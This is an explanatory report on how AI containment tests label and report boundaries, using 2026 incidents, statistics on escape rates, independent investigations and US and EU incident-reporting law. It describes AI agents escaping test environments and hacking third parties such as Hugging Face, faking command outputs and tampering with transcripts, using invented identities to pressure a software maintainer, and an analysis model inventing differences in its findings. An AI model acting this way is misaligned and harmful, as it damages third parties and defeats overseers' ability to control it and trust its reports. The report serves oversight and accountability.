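PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* offers a typical sentence to rewrite. It refers to reports that "OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform". This is accurate, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI had invited the escape or whether Hugging Face had agreed to be a target. A clearer version would be:

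During a hacking test in July 2026, agents running OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in a barrier that OpenAI relied on to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test.

The rewrite is more than three times as long. Headlines have less room, but "OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face" is only eight words long and couldn't apply to a planned escape.

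### How to count crossings

Suppose the tester in the example does 200 independent runs. In 60 of them, the agent gets the B1 marker by using the planted setting. In 3, it gets the marker by another route, such as a default password on range-1. The agent does not cross B2 in any run.

The result for B1 is 63 planned escapes in 200 runs, or 31.5%. Another 200 runs would give a somewhat different number, so the report should include a 95% confidence interval, which here is about 25% to 38%. A Canadian government post, ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends such intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be any better.

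The report should also separate the 60 runs in which the model exploited the planted setting from the 3 that revealed a weakness in range-1 the tester didn't know about. The model's success rate on the planted setting is 60 in 200. The other three runs are a reason to check whether B2 or B3 has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues made the same separation in ExploitGym.

The zero for B2 is easier to misread, because a boundary that can be crossed may still show no crossings in 200 runs. If the chance of a crossing in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%, which is 1.49% for 200 runs. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, 1.5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

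The tester can say that the data are compatible with anything from no crossings to about 15 in every 1,000 runs. That isn't very reassuring for a barrier that protects real computers, because each crossing would be a real escape.

Failure rates that matter in practice can be far too low for 200 runs to detect. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, roughly the ceiling Irregular gave for its incidents, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing a failure in 200 runs. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a crossing. Most of the evidence that B2 is sound therefore has to come from examining and attacking it directly.

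The denominator can be misleading too. An agent in the example would normally have to leave the container before it could attack the barrier around range-1, and agents left it in only 63 runs. The upper limit on how often those agents go on to cross B2 is 3 divided by 63, or nearly 5%. Even that may be too low, because the run ends when the agent obtains the B1 marker, so most of them had little time to try anything else. The limit of 1.5% applies to this test as the tester ran it, and a determined attack on B2 could succeed far more often.

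All these figures assume that runs don't affect one another. In AISI's July test, agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and OpenAI's agents shared a message board. When runs share storage or a network, 200 runs may provide no more information than a handful of independent ones. The register helps because its entry for B3 shows that each run had its own mirror.

Reporting a single "escape rate" for the whole test would be a mistake, because it could hide the most important event. If one agent had crossed B2, adding it to the total for B1 would only raise that total from 63 to 64. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on evaluations, similarly recommends that testers report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as averages, because a system that fails rarely but catastrophically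 may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly.

The tester could report the whole result like this:

> Agents escaped the container, which had a planted weakness, in 63 of 200 runs (95% interval 25% to 38%). In three of those runs, they used a route the testers had not planned. No agent crossed the virtual machine's boundary, which the testers relied on (95% upper limit 1.5% per run). Runs ended when the agent found the flag, so few agents had time to attack that boundary.

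### What existing guidance asks for

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed of the main guides. It has 28 criteria, and a company's report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) has since used it to assess recent releases. Several criteria would help with containment tests. Under these, a report should give the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, a list of the active safeguards and, for tests of agents, at least a high-level description of the environment.

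STREAM has no criterion for reporting which boundaries the tester relied on, so a company could get full marks for a report that leaves readers unable to tell a planned escape from a real one. The criterion is missing partly because the first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, most of which don't involve an agent that could break out of anything. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

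An extra criterion could follow STREAM's pattern of setting a minimum requirement and a further one for full credit. To meet the minimum, the report would state whether each boundary contained a planted weakness, was meant to hold or was deliberately open. For full credit, it would also state whether and where the tester registered these labels before the test.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. According to Princeton University, it includes practices for reporting statistical uncertainty, sharing evaluation details and qualifying claims properly. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

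The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a precondition for judging whether an agent is safe. In their own work, an AI auditor checks each transcript for violations of constraints the researchers set beforehand. A boundary register could supply such constraints for a containment test, because it already defines what counts as a crossing.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by the Box Commons, a group that promotes safety credentials for AI agents, welcomes the draft's coverage of agents' budgets and stopping conditions. But it objects that the advice on qualified claims is written for technical readers, although insurers and regulators also use the results. The events of 2026 support this objection, because many people who had never read a system card had to decide what "escaped" meant.

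NAAIMES's document formally excludes tests of agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them. It recommends that testers keep full logs, including the model's interactions with its environment, and record the exact version of the test code. It also recommends labelling each log to show whether the run was for debugging, for development or for the final result. Adding the version of the boundary register to that label would be a small change and would let an investigator see at once what the tester had intended in any particular run.

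The same document recommends turning off internet access where it isn't essential, but the purpose is to stop models from looking up answers. Like the other two guides, it mainly addresses whether a score is valid, and a score can be valid even if the agent damaged something outside the test while earning it.

Documentation standards for AI products don't cover how to label or report test boundaries either. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, provides templates for models and datasets but leaves whole AI systems for later because documentation practices for them are less mature. A sandbox with its network, mirror and agent is such a system.

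### Does disclosure spoil tests or help attackers?

Testers can disclose that a container had a planted weakness without revealing what the weakness was. With this label, readers know how to interpret an escape. Testers have good reason to keep the weakness itself secret, because developers may train later models on published material, and the test loses value if a model has read about the weakness and doesn't have to find it. The label gives away much less, and an agent that has to escape from the container has usually been told that a way out exists anyway.

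If even the label is sensitive, the tester can publish only the hash until the test is retired. Testers can also keep the questions secret and still disclose the barriers around them. ISED Canada recommends keeping a large part of a test set private, and suggests that impartial outside bodies hold it. PYMNTS reports that NIST has started a similar programme that evaluates models on data they can't have seen.

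A subtler risk is that models learn to recognise tests. If every tester placed markers in files with similar names and described the markers in published registers, a future model might avoid those files and appear better behaved than it is. Testers should therefore keep the markers' names and locations out of the public version of the register and vary them from run to run.

The worry about attackers is more serious for B2 and B3 than for B1 because the B2 and B3 entries describe real infrastructure that the tester may still be using. A list of its software versions and network routes would be very useful to an intruder. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge the general problem that evaluation results which help users can also help malicious actors.

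ISED Canada's approach is to give different readers different amounts of detail. If a register followed this approach, the public would get each boundary's name and intended state, a summary of the agent's instructions and the number of crossings. A government institute or another trusted body would also get the enforcement details, the checks and the logs. If an agent had found a previously unknown flaw, the maker of the affected software would get a full description before anyone else, as JFrog did from OpenAI.

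STREAM has a similar rule for sensitive details. A developer may leave them out of its public report without losing marks, provided it gives them to an independent party and that party confirms this in the report. The public then doesn't have to rely on the developer alone, though it still has to trust a party it didn't choose.

Keeping a register should add little work, even for testers who have only two or three days to report on a model. Each environment needs only one register, which can cover thousands of simulations, and most of its fields take a sentence each. Carrying out the checks is the slow part, but the tester needs to do that anyway.

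## How can outsiders check what a tester says about its boundaries?

A published hash can't show that the labels in a boundary register are true. For most of the 2026 incidents, outsiders have had to rely on announcements by the organisations whose tests went wrong. Those organisations know best what they intended, but they also have the most to gain from a flattering description.

### What a tester gains from the wrong label

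A tester that calls a real failure a planned test looks competent and avoids awkward questions about its other tests. If it instead presents a planned test as a dramatic escape, its model looks powerful, which may impress customers and investors. A company can also describe a real failure accurately but dwell on how capable the model was. Much of the criticism in 2026 was about this last kind of framing.

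After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports her objection that OpenAI had presented the attack as a partnership with the company it had hacked. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that nobody would marvel at a chemical company's product if it ate through its container.

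Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel, who thought that talk of AI "going rogue" moved the blame from the people running the experiment to the model. Heather Ceylan, security chief at the software company Box, noted that the announcement made both companies look good.

Some people went further and called the attack itself a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this "ridiculous", since OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, and law enforcement became involved. (The columnist discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.) A German blog post, *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), quotes a reply from the X user jd_pressman, who pointed out that the stunt theory implies Hugging Face lied to the police. If Hugging Face didn't lie, the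 theory requires that OpenAI thought giving another company grounds for a criminal complaint would be good for business.

These replies address the stunt theory, but not the milder claim that OpenAI framed a real failure to its advantage. Platformer doubts that any benefit from such framing could outweigh the damage of seeming unable to control a model. But OpenAI had already suffered that damage by the time it wrote the announcement, and it could still choose flattering words.

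Anthropic faced similar suspicions. In April, NewsX reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had dismissed the excitement over Mythos Preview as "BS from self-delusion" and argued that smaller models could probably do much the same. Outside tests can help with this kind of dispute, and Mythos Preview's lead on SandboxEscapeBench suggests that its skill at breaking out was real. But no test score can show whether Anthropic was relying on the network limit the model got past.

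In July, Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* that it was hard not to see Anthropic's disclosure as marketing, partly because Anthropic had stressed that its newest model stopped after recognising a real target. The suspicion was reasonable, since that stop turned out to be largely luck. However, Anthropic published that finding itself, even though it weakened the company's earlier account, and a tester's statement deserves more trust when it makes the tester look worse.

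### What can each kind of evidence show about intent?

The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest on whether the testers meant a boundary to hold.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's statement | Which barriers the tester now says it relied on | Whether the tester thought so before the test |
| Published transcripts | What the testers told the agent, and what it did | What the testers believed about the barriers |
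| Evidence from the affected party | That it hadn't agreed to be a target | Whether barriers inside the test were planted or meant to hold |
| Configuration records and network logs | Who changed which setting and when, and what traffic got through | Why someone changed a setting, unless they wrote down a reason |
| An independent investigation | How the other evidence fits together, and what staff say when questioned | Anything beyond its scope or access |

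A tester's statement is weak evidence partly because the tester can revise it. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that Anthropic's September account contradicts the explanation it gave in July. The change doesn't necessarily mean the first version was dishonest, since Anthropic said in July that its post reflected its understanding at the time and that it would update any details that changed.

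Complete transcripts would let outsiders check the prompts and the route an agent took. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release its agents' traces for the whole research community to study, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. But a hole left by accident looks the same to an agent as one left on purpose, so even complete transcripts might not show whether the hole was deliberate. If a tester publishes only a few transcripts, readers also have to trust how it chose them.

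The affected party's records are valuable because the tester doesn't control them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis. In AISI's case, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service, so AISI wasn't the only source reporting the misconduct. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left on the site. This was sensible because later agents had reused such material, but outsiders can no longer examine it there.

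Many victims have no such evidence, because they never notice the attack. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't detected the intrusions.

Victims can have their own interests too. Delangue asked OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Delangue said Hugging Face strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He knows whether Hugging Face had agreed to a test, but can only infer what OpenAI intended.

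Configuration records, such as the change history of Irregular's network settings, come closest to showing intent, especially if they date from before the run. But the tester holds these records and may not want to publish them, because they describe systems it still uses. So someone whom both the tester and the public trust has to inspect them privately.

It also helps when two organisations with opposing interests study the same records. After AISI's incident, AISI had a reason to blame the model, and Anthropic had a reason to blame the test. UK AISI notes that Anthropic did its analysis independently. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or greater awareness of being tested.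 The finding about Mythos 5 is more credible because it was unwelcome to Anthropic. Why newer models behave better is still an open question, which a reader of only one analysis might not have realised.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three days after announcing the attack, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. On 29 July, it agreed to let the three investigators from METR and Redwood study the agents' behaviour.

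OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the later attacks on its own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misconduct. The question was fair because many of the agents had impossible tasks, but a "yes" would also move some of the blame from OpenAI to the benchmark.

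The seven questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the benchmark, but not which barriers OpenAI had been relying on. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. METR writes that the agents were "meant to be fully isolated from one another", but its job didn't include verifying how OpenAI had designed that isolation. Hugging Face's early report to law enforcement is therefore still better evidence on whether the containment failure was real.

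METR's remit also excluded whether the agents had used the message board to hack other targets, apart from any they attacked on the way to Hugging Face. A month after METR's report, OpenAI published results from a much broader review of its models' actions in training and testing. It had notified "dozens of third parties" of cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or harmed a website or service. Some of the websites belonged to governments and universities. Marcus (2026) complained in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* that OpenAI was still calling attacks "interactions". Readers who took METR's report as a full account of OpenAI's problems would have badly underestimated them.

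The investigators' understanding of the attack itself depended on which transcripts OpenAI gave them. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
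| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of activity on the main message board |

After the first visit, METR proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that a complete set would take much longer to assemble. If METR had published after the second visit, it would have seen less than a third of the relevant activity and missed that the agents had successfully faked their own records. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more data, but it also decided whether the investigators would get it.

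To check whether the final set of transcripts was nearly complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. It found the exact action for 93. Other investigations could use the same method to check one kind of record selected by a company against another kind. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the two sets weren't fully independent.

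According to The Decoder, METR said in July that for a thorough investigation, investigators would need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or recreate the incidents, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators eventually got most of the relevant transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it even for its own researchers. The scope of their investigation did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training.

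OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes a redaction.

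Some readers argued online that no report is independent if the company under investigation can cut material from it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, which is a real limit on its independence. Still, the published report contains findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, including evidence that agents had tampered with their transcripts, so OpenAI didn't use its right to cut material to remove everything embarrassing.

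The reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, is a more serious weakness. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted malicious code under an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and that agent suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved it.

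METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but couldn't rule it out. The investigators had little choice but to use AI, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A model from another developer might have been more impartial, although OpenAI might not want a competitor's model to process its transcripts. The exact counts in the report therefore deserve less confidence than the broad course of events, which also fits what Hugging Face found.

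### METR's reviews for Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic offered METR broader terms for investigating the break-ins during its tests at Irregular. Anthropic announced the initial agreement on 9 September. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. METR could therefore look for a wider pattern, which the scope of the OpenAI investigation had ruled out.

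AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident, but the two were still working out the scope. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published findings on Anthropic's or AISI's incidents.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October, covers part of a general risk report and is based only on that document. It is not the missing report on Anthropic, though readers could easily mistake it for that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review. A right of veto matters even when unused, because outsiders would probably never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

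Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems that month. Anthropic announced that it can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. With this kind of access, an investigator could look up an old network setting without waiting for the company to select the relevant records.

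METR also runs agent evaluations, so it too has boundaries for outsiders to check. In August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. For now, this finding rests on METR's own statement, and a first scan can miss an incident, as Anthropic's did.

### How secondary accounts go wrong, and get corrected

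Most people will never read an investigator's report, so the labels that news outlets and databases give an incident matter a lot. Axios corrected its story about Anthropic's July disclosure to explain that a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet. The editor's note adds that, "per Anthropic", the models did not escape. This is a good correction because it distinguishes an open connection from a broken barrier and names the source of the claim.

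But the correction could be no more reliable than Anthropic's account at the time. In the corrected story, Axios also says that Mythos 5 published its malicious package "believing it was part of a simulation", an explanation Anthropic withdrew in September. Axios was reporting what Anthropic had said in July, so a reader who finds the story now needs to check whether Anthropic has since changed its account.

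Readers can spot other errors within a single article. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) begins by reporting that Mythos Preview reached the internet "without authorisation". The next paragraph explains that the model had been told to try to escape. Someone who reads only the headline and the opening will think the model escaped on its own initiative.

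The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, handled the same episode more carefully. Its *Incident 1613* (2026) covers only the model's unrequested posting of exploit details on public websites. The editors explicitly exclude the escape and the email because the user had asked for both. The entry could still mislead anyone who uses the database to count incidents. It gives the incident date as 7 April, which is when Anthropic disclosed the episode, and the editors didn't create the entry until 30 July. One of its three attached reports, from Tech Newsday, has "escapes" in the headline.

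The entry for AISI's test is less consistent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) correctly describes 19 "unsanctioned actions" and doesn't call them an escape. It says no resulting real-world harm was identified, but the standard field for affected parties lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly "harmed". The agents did target such people, so "targeted" would be more accurate. The summary also leaves out that AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. The attached reports include a Washington Post article with a headline about AI models "breaking out of their cages".

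The database could avoid much of this confusion by adding a field for the intended state of each boundary, with "unknown" as an option and a note of who supplied the answer. For Incident 1633, the field would read "internet access: deliberately open, according to AISI".

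## When does the law treat a crossed boundary in a test as an incident?

The AI Incident Database has no field for what testers intended, but three US states have made the purpose of a test part of their legal definition of a reportable incident. The wording comes from the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

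- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The deception clause also requires that the deception happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and that it demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

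A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

### Where the purpose of a test matters

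The other three clauses depend on harm and have no exception for tests. If an agent crashed a hospital's computers during a planned escape and a patient died, having asked for the escape would not excuse the developer from reporting a loss of control.

The deception clause doesn't require any harm, so whether a developer has to report deception can depend on the purpose of the test. Suppose a model fakes a log to fool its developer's monitoring, in a way that demonstrates the risk the clause requires. The developer has to report this if it happens during ordinary coding work, but not if it happens in a test built to see whether the model would fake logs.

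"This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, so the exception doesn't cover every evaluation. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure whether agents could exploit software flaws. If an agent fooled OpenAI's monitors during that test, the exception probably wouldn't apply. SandboxEscapeBench is a harder case, because its testers ask agents to defeat a control but not to deceive anyone. It is also unclear whether exploiting a software flaw counts as a "deceptive technique."

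A bigger difficulty is that the exception applies to a whole evaluation, which can include both planted boundaries and ones meant to hold. Suppose a developer tests whether an agent will hide sabotage from a mock monitor, and the agent also tampers with the real logs. Read literally, the exception covers both acts because both happened in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, even though the developer had planned only for the first. A court could read the exception more narrowly, and the text doesn't settle the question.

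The exception doesn't require the developer to have designed the evaluation, so a test by an outside tester such as Irregular or AISI could qualify. But the clause covers only the developer's own controls and monitoring, so it's unclear whether it counts if an agent fools the outside tester's monitoring.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four-part definition, including the exception for evaluations. The main differences are in the deadlines. The current version of the RAISE Act is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

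| Law | When incident reporting starts | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
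| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force since August 2025 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |

The starting dates for New York and Illinois come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois delays its requirements for published safety frameworks and independent audits until 2028. In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

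The length of the deadline could have mattered after OpenAI's alert of 27 June. If the facts known to OpenAI's responders that day had qualified as a critical safety incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack.

The state laws cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and outsiders usually can't check how many a model used. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the civil penalties for failing to report. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

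The EU's AI Act has lower harm thresholds. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

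The Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. An incident with an internal research model might therefore not be covered, whatever the purpose of the test. The Act has no specific exception for tests designed to elicit deception, and it doesn't clearly address a supposedly sealed test that reaches the real world by accident.

### Four ways to cross a boundary

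The next table applies the three state laws to the main patterns in the 2026 cases.

| Pattern | Harm clauses | Deception clause |
|---|---|---|
| Planned escape | Met only if the escape causes death, injury or catastrophic damage | Not met if the test was designed to elicit deception of the developer. Unclear if it was designed only to elicit an escape |
| Real escape that harms a third party | Met by death or bodily injury, but not by data theft or ordinary financial loss | Possibly met if the agent deceived the developer to get past its controls or monitoring |
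| Misconfiguration | Not met by the error alone | Not met by the error alone, because no model has deceived anyone |
| Out-of-scope action through an open path | The same harm thresholds apply. Unclear whether the developer has "lost control" | Usually not met, because the agent had no need to deceive the developer |

The harm thresholds leave a large gap, since an autonomous cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage but injured nobody would probably not meet any of them. SB 53's separate section on whistleblowers has a lower threshold, under which a theft of model weights that damages property counts as a critical safety incident. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments limited the clauses on weights and loss of control to cases involving death or bodily injury.

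None of the three laws defines "loss of control". A developer clearly loses control when an agent defeats its containment. AISI's agents did things nobody had authorised, but they used a connection that AISI had deliberately opened, so it is less clear that they were out of their developers' control.

AISI's case also shows how narrow the deception clause is, because the clause covers only deception of the developer and Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer. The model invented identities to pressure the maintainer, and Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes AISI as saying it had never before seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person in the real world.

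A misconfiguration that isn't a critical safety incident can still break the law. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If a developer promised in its framework to verify isolation before every high-risk test and then didn't, California could seek a penalty even if no agent had exploited the misconfiguration.

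### Did OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face?

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports, citing Politico, that the attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. That is probably right about the harm clauses, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the public accounts don't suggest damage anywhere near $1 billion.

It's less clear whether the deception clause applies. The faked command outputs that METR found could count as deceiving OpenAI to subvert its monitoring. ExploitGym wasn't designed to elicit this, so the exception probably wouldn't apply. But the fakery must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The fakes METR examined were small and obvious, but the agents were taking part in an autonomous cyberattack. SB 53 doesn't explain how to measure the increase, and reasonable lawyers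 could disagree.

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. Mission Local reports that state lawmakers called it "unclear" whether AI companies are following state law.

Confidentiality also makes mistaken or self-serving uses of the exception hard to detect. A developer that decides its test was designed to elicit the deception doesn't have to report it, so the state may never review that decision. Members of the public can also file reports, but they would first have to learn of the event.

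OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that OpenAI's leaders opposed and that never became law, would have covered the incident.

### What officials have done

State officials have mostly relied on broader laws. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI was only testing it internally. The mistake matters legally because California, New York and Illinois impose separate duties on developers that make a model available to others.

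KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. The same month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that his office then served OpenAI with a subpoena, and that the Federal Trade Commission was probably escalating its own inquiry into several developers.

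California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Neither claim requires a critical safety incident.

OpenAI has said its controls were meant to isolate the agents, but Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a court accepts that argument, OpenAI's intention to contain the agents will be a weak defence. It would matter more whether OpenAI had good reason to trust its barriers, and the alerts before the attack make that harder to show.

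The complaint is less reliable on how OpenAI discovered the problem. It states that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, its staff had traced an alert to ExploitGym a day earlier.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without a description of each case, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many were real escapes and how many were out-of-scope actions through open paths. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide that detail. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

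Advocacy groups have also sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private groups can't seek the penalties in SB 53 because only the attorney general can sue for them.

According to ComplexDiscovery, a June 2026 federal executive order created a voluntary scheme for early access to frontier models and ruled out using the order to require licences. In Britain, the tester, AISI, was itself a government body. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem and called it "a serious security incident".

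### Records that could support the exception

The state laws don't list the records a developer needs in order to use the exception for evaluations, or specify who has to prove that it applies. But their wording suggests what a developer should be able to show.

The most important record is a test plan, dated before the run, that names the behaviour the testers wanted to elicit. "Test of whether the agent falsifies its logs to deceive the monitor" would fit the wording of the exception, but "Test of cyber capabilities" would be too vague. The agent's instructions and the scoring rules should match the plan, because a test that gives no opportunity or reason to deceive is hard to present as one designed to elicit deception.

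The developer also needs logs that connect the deception to that test. This could be difficult if agents from different tests share infrastructure, as OpenAI's did. If a court reads the exception narrowly, a boundary register would show which monitor was part of the test and which one the developer was relying on.

A record of what staff knew and when would help establish when the reporting period began. If the developer decides not to report, it should also write down why, including its assessment of catastrophic risk. From 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to check whether large developers follow the state's rules on safety frameworks. These frameworks must cover how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, so the auditors could ask to see records of decisions not to report.

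The same records could protect a developer accused of mislabelling an event. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that described a real failure as a planned test could break this rule if the description concerned catastrophic risk. A dated register that supported the description would be evidence of good faith.

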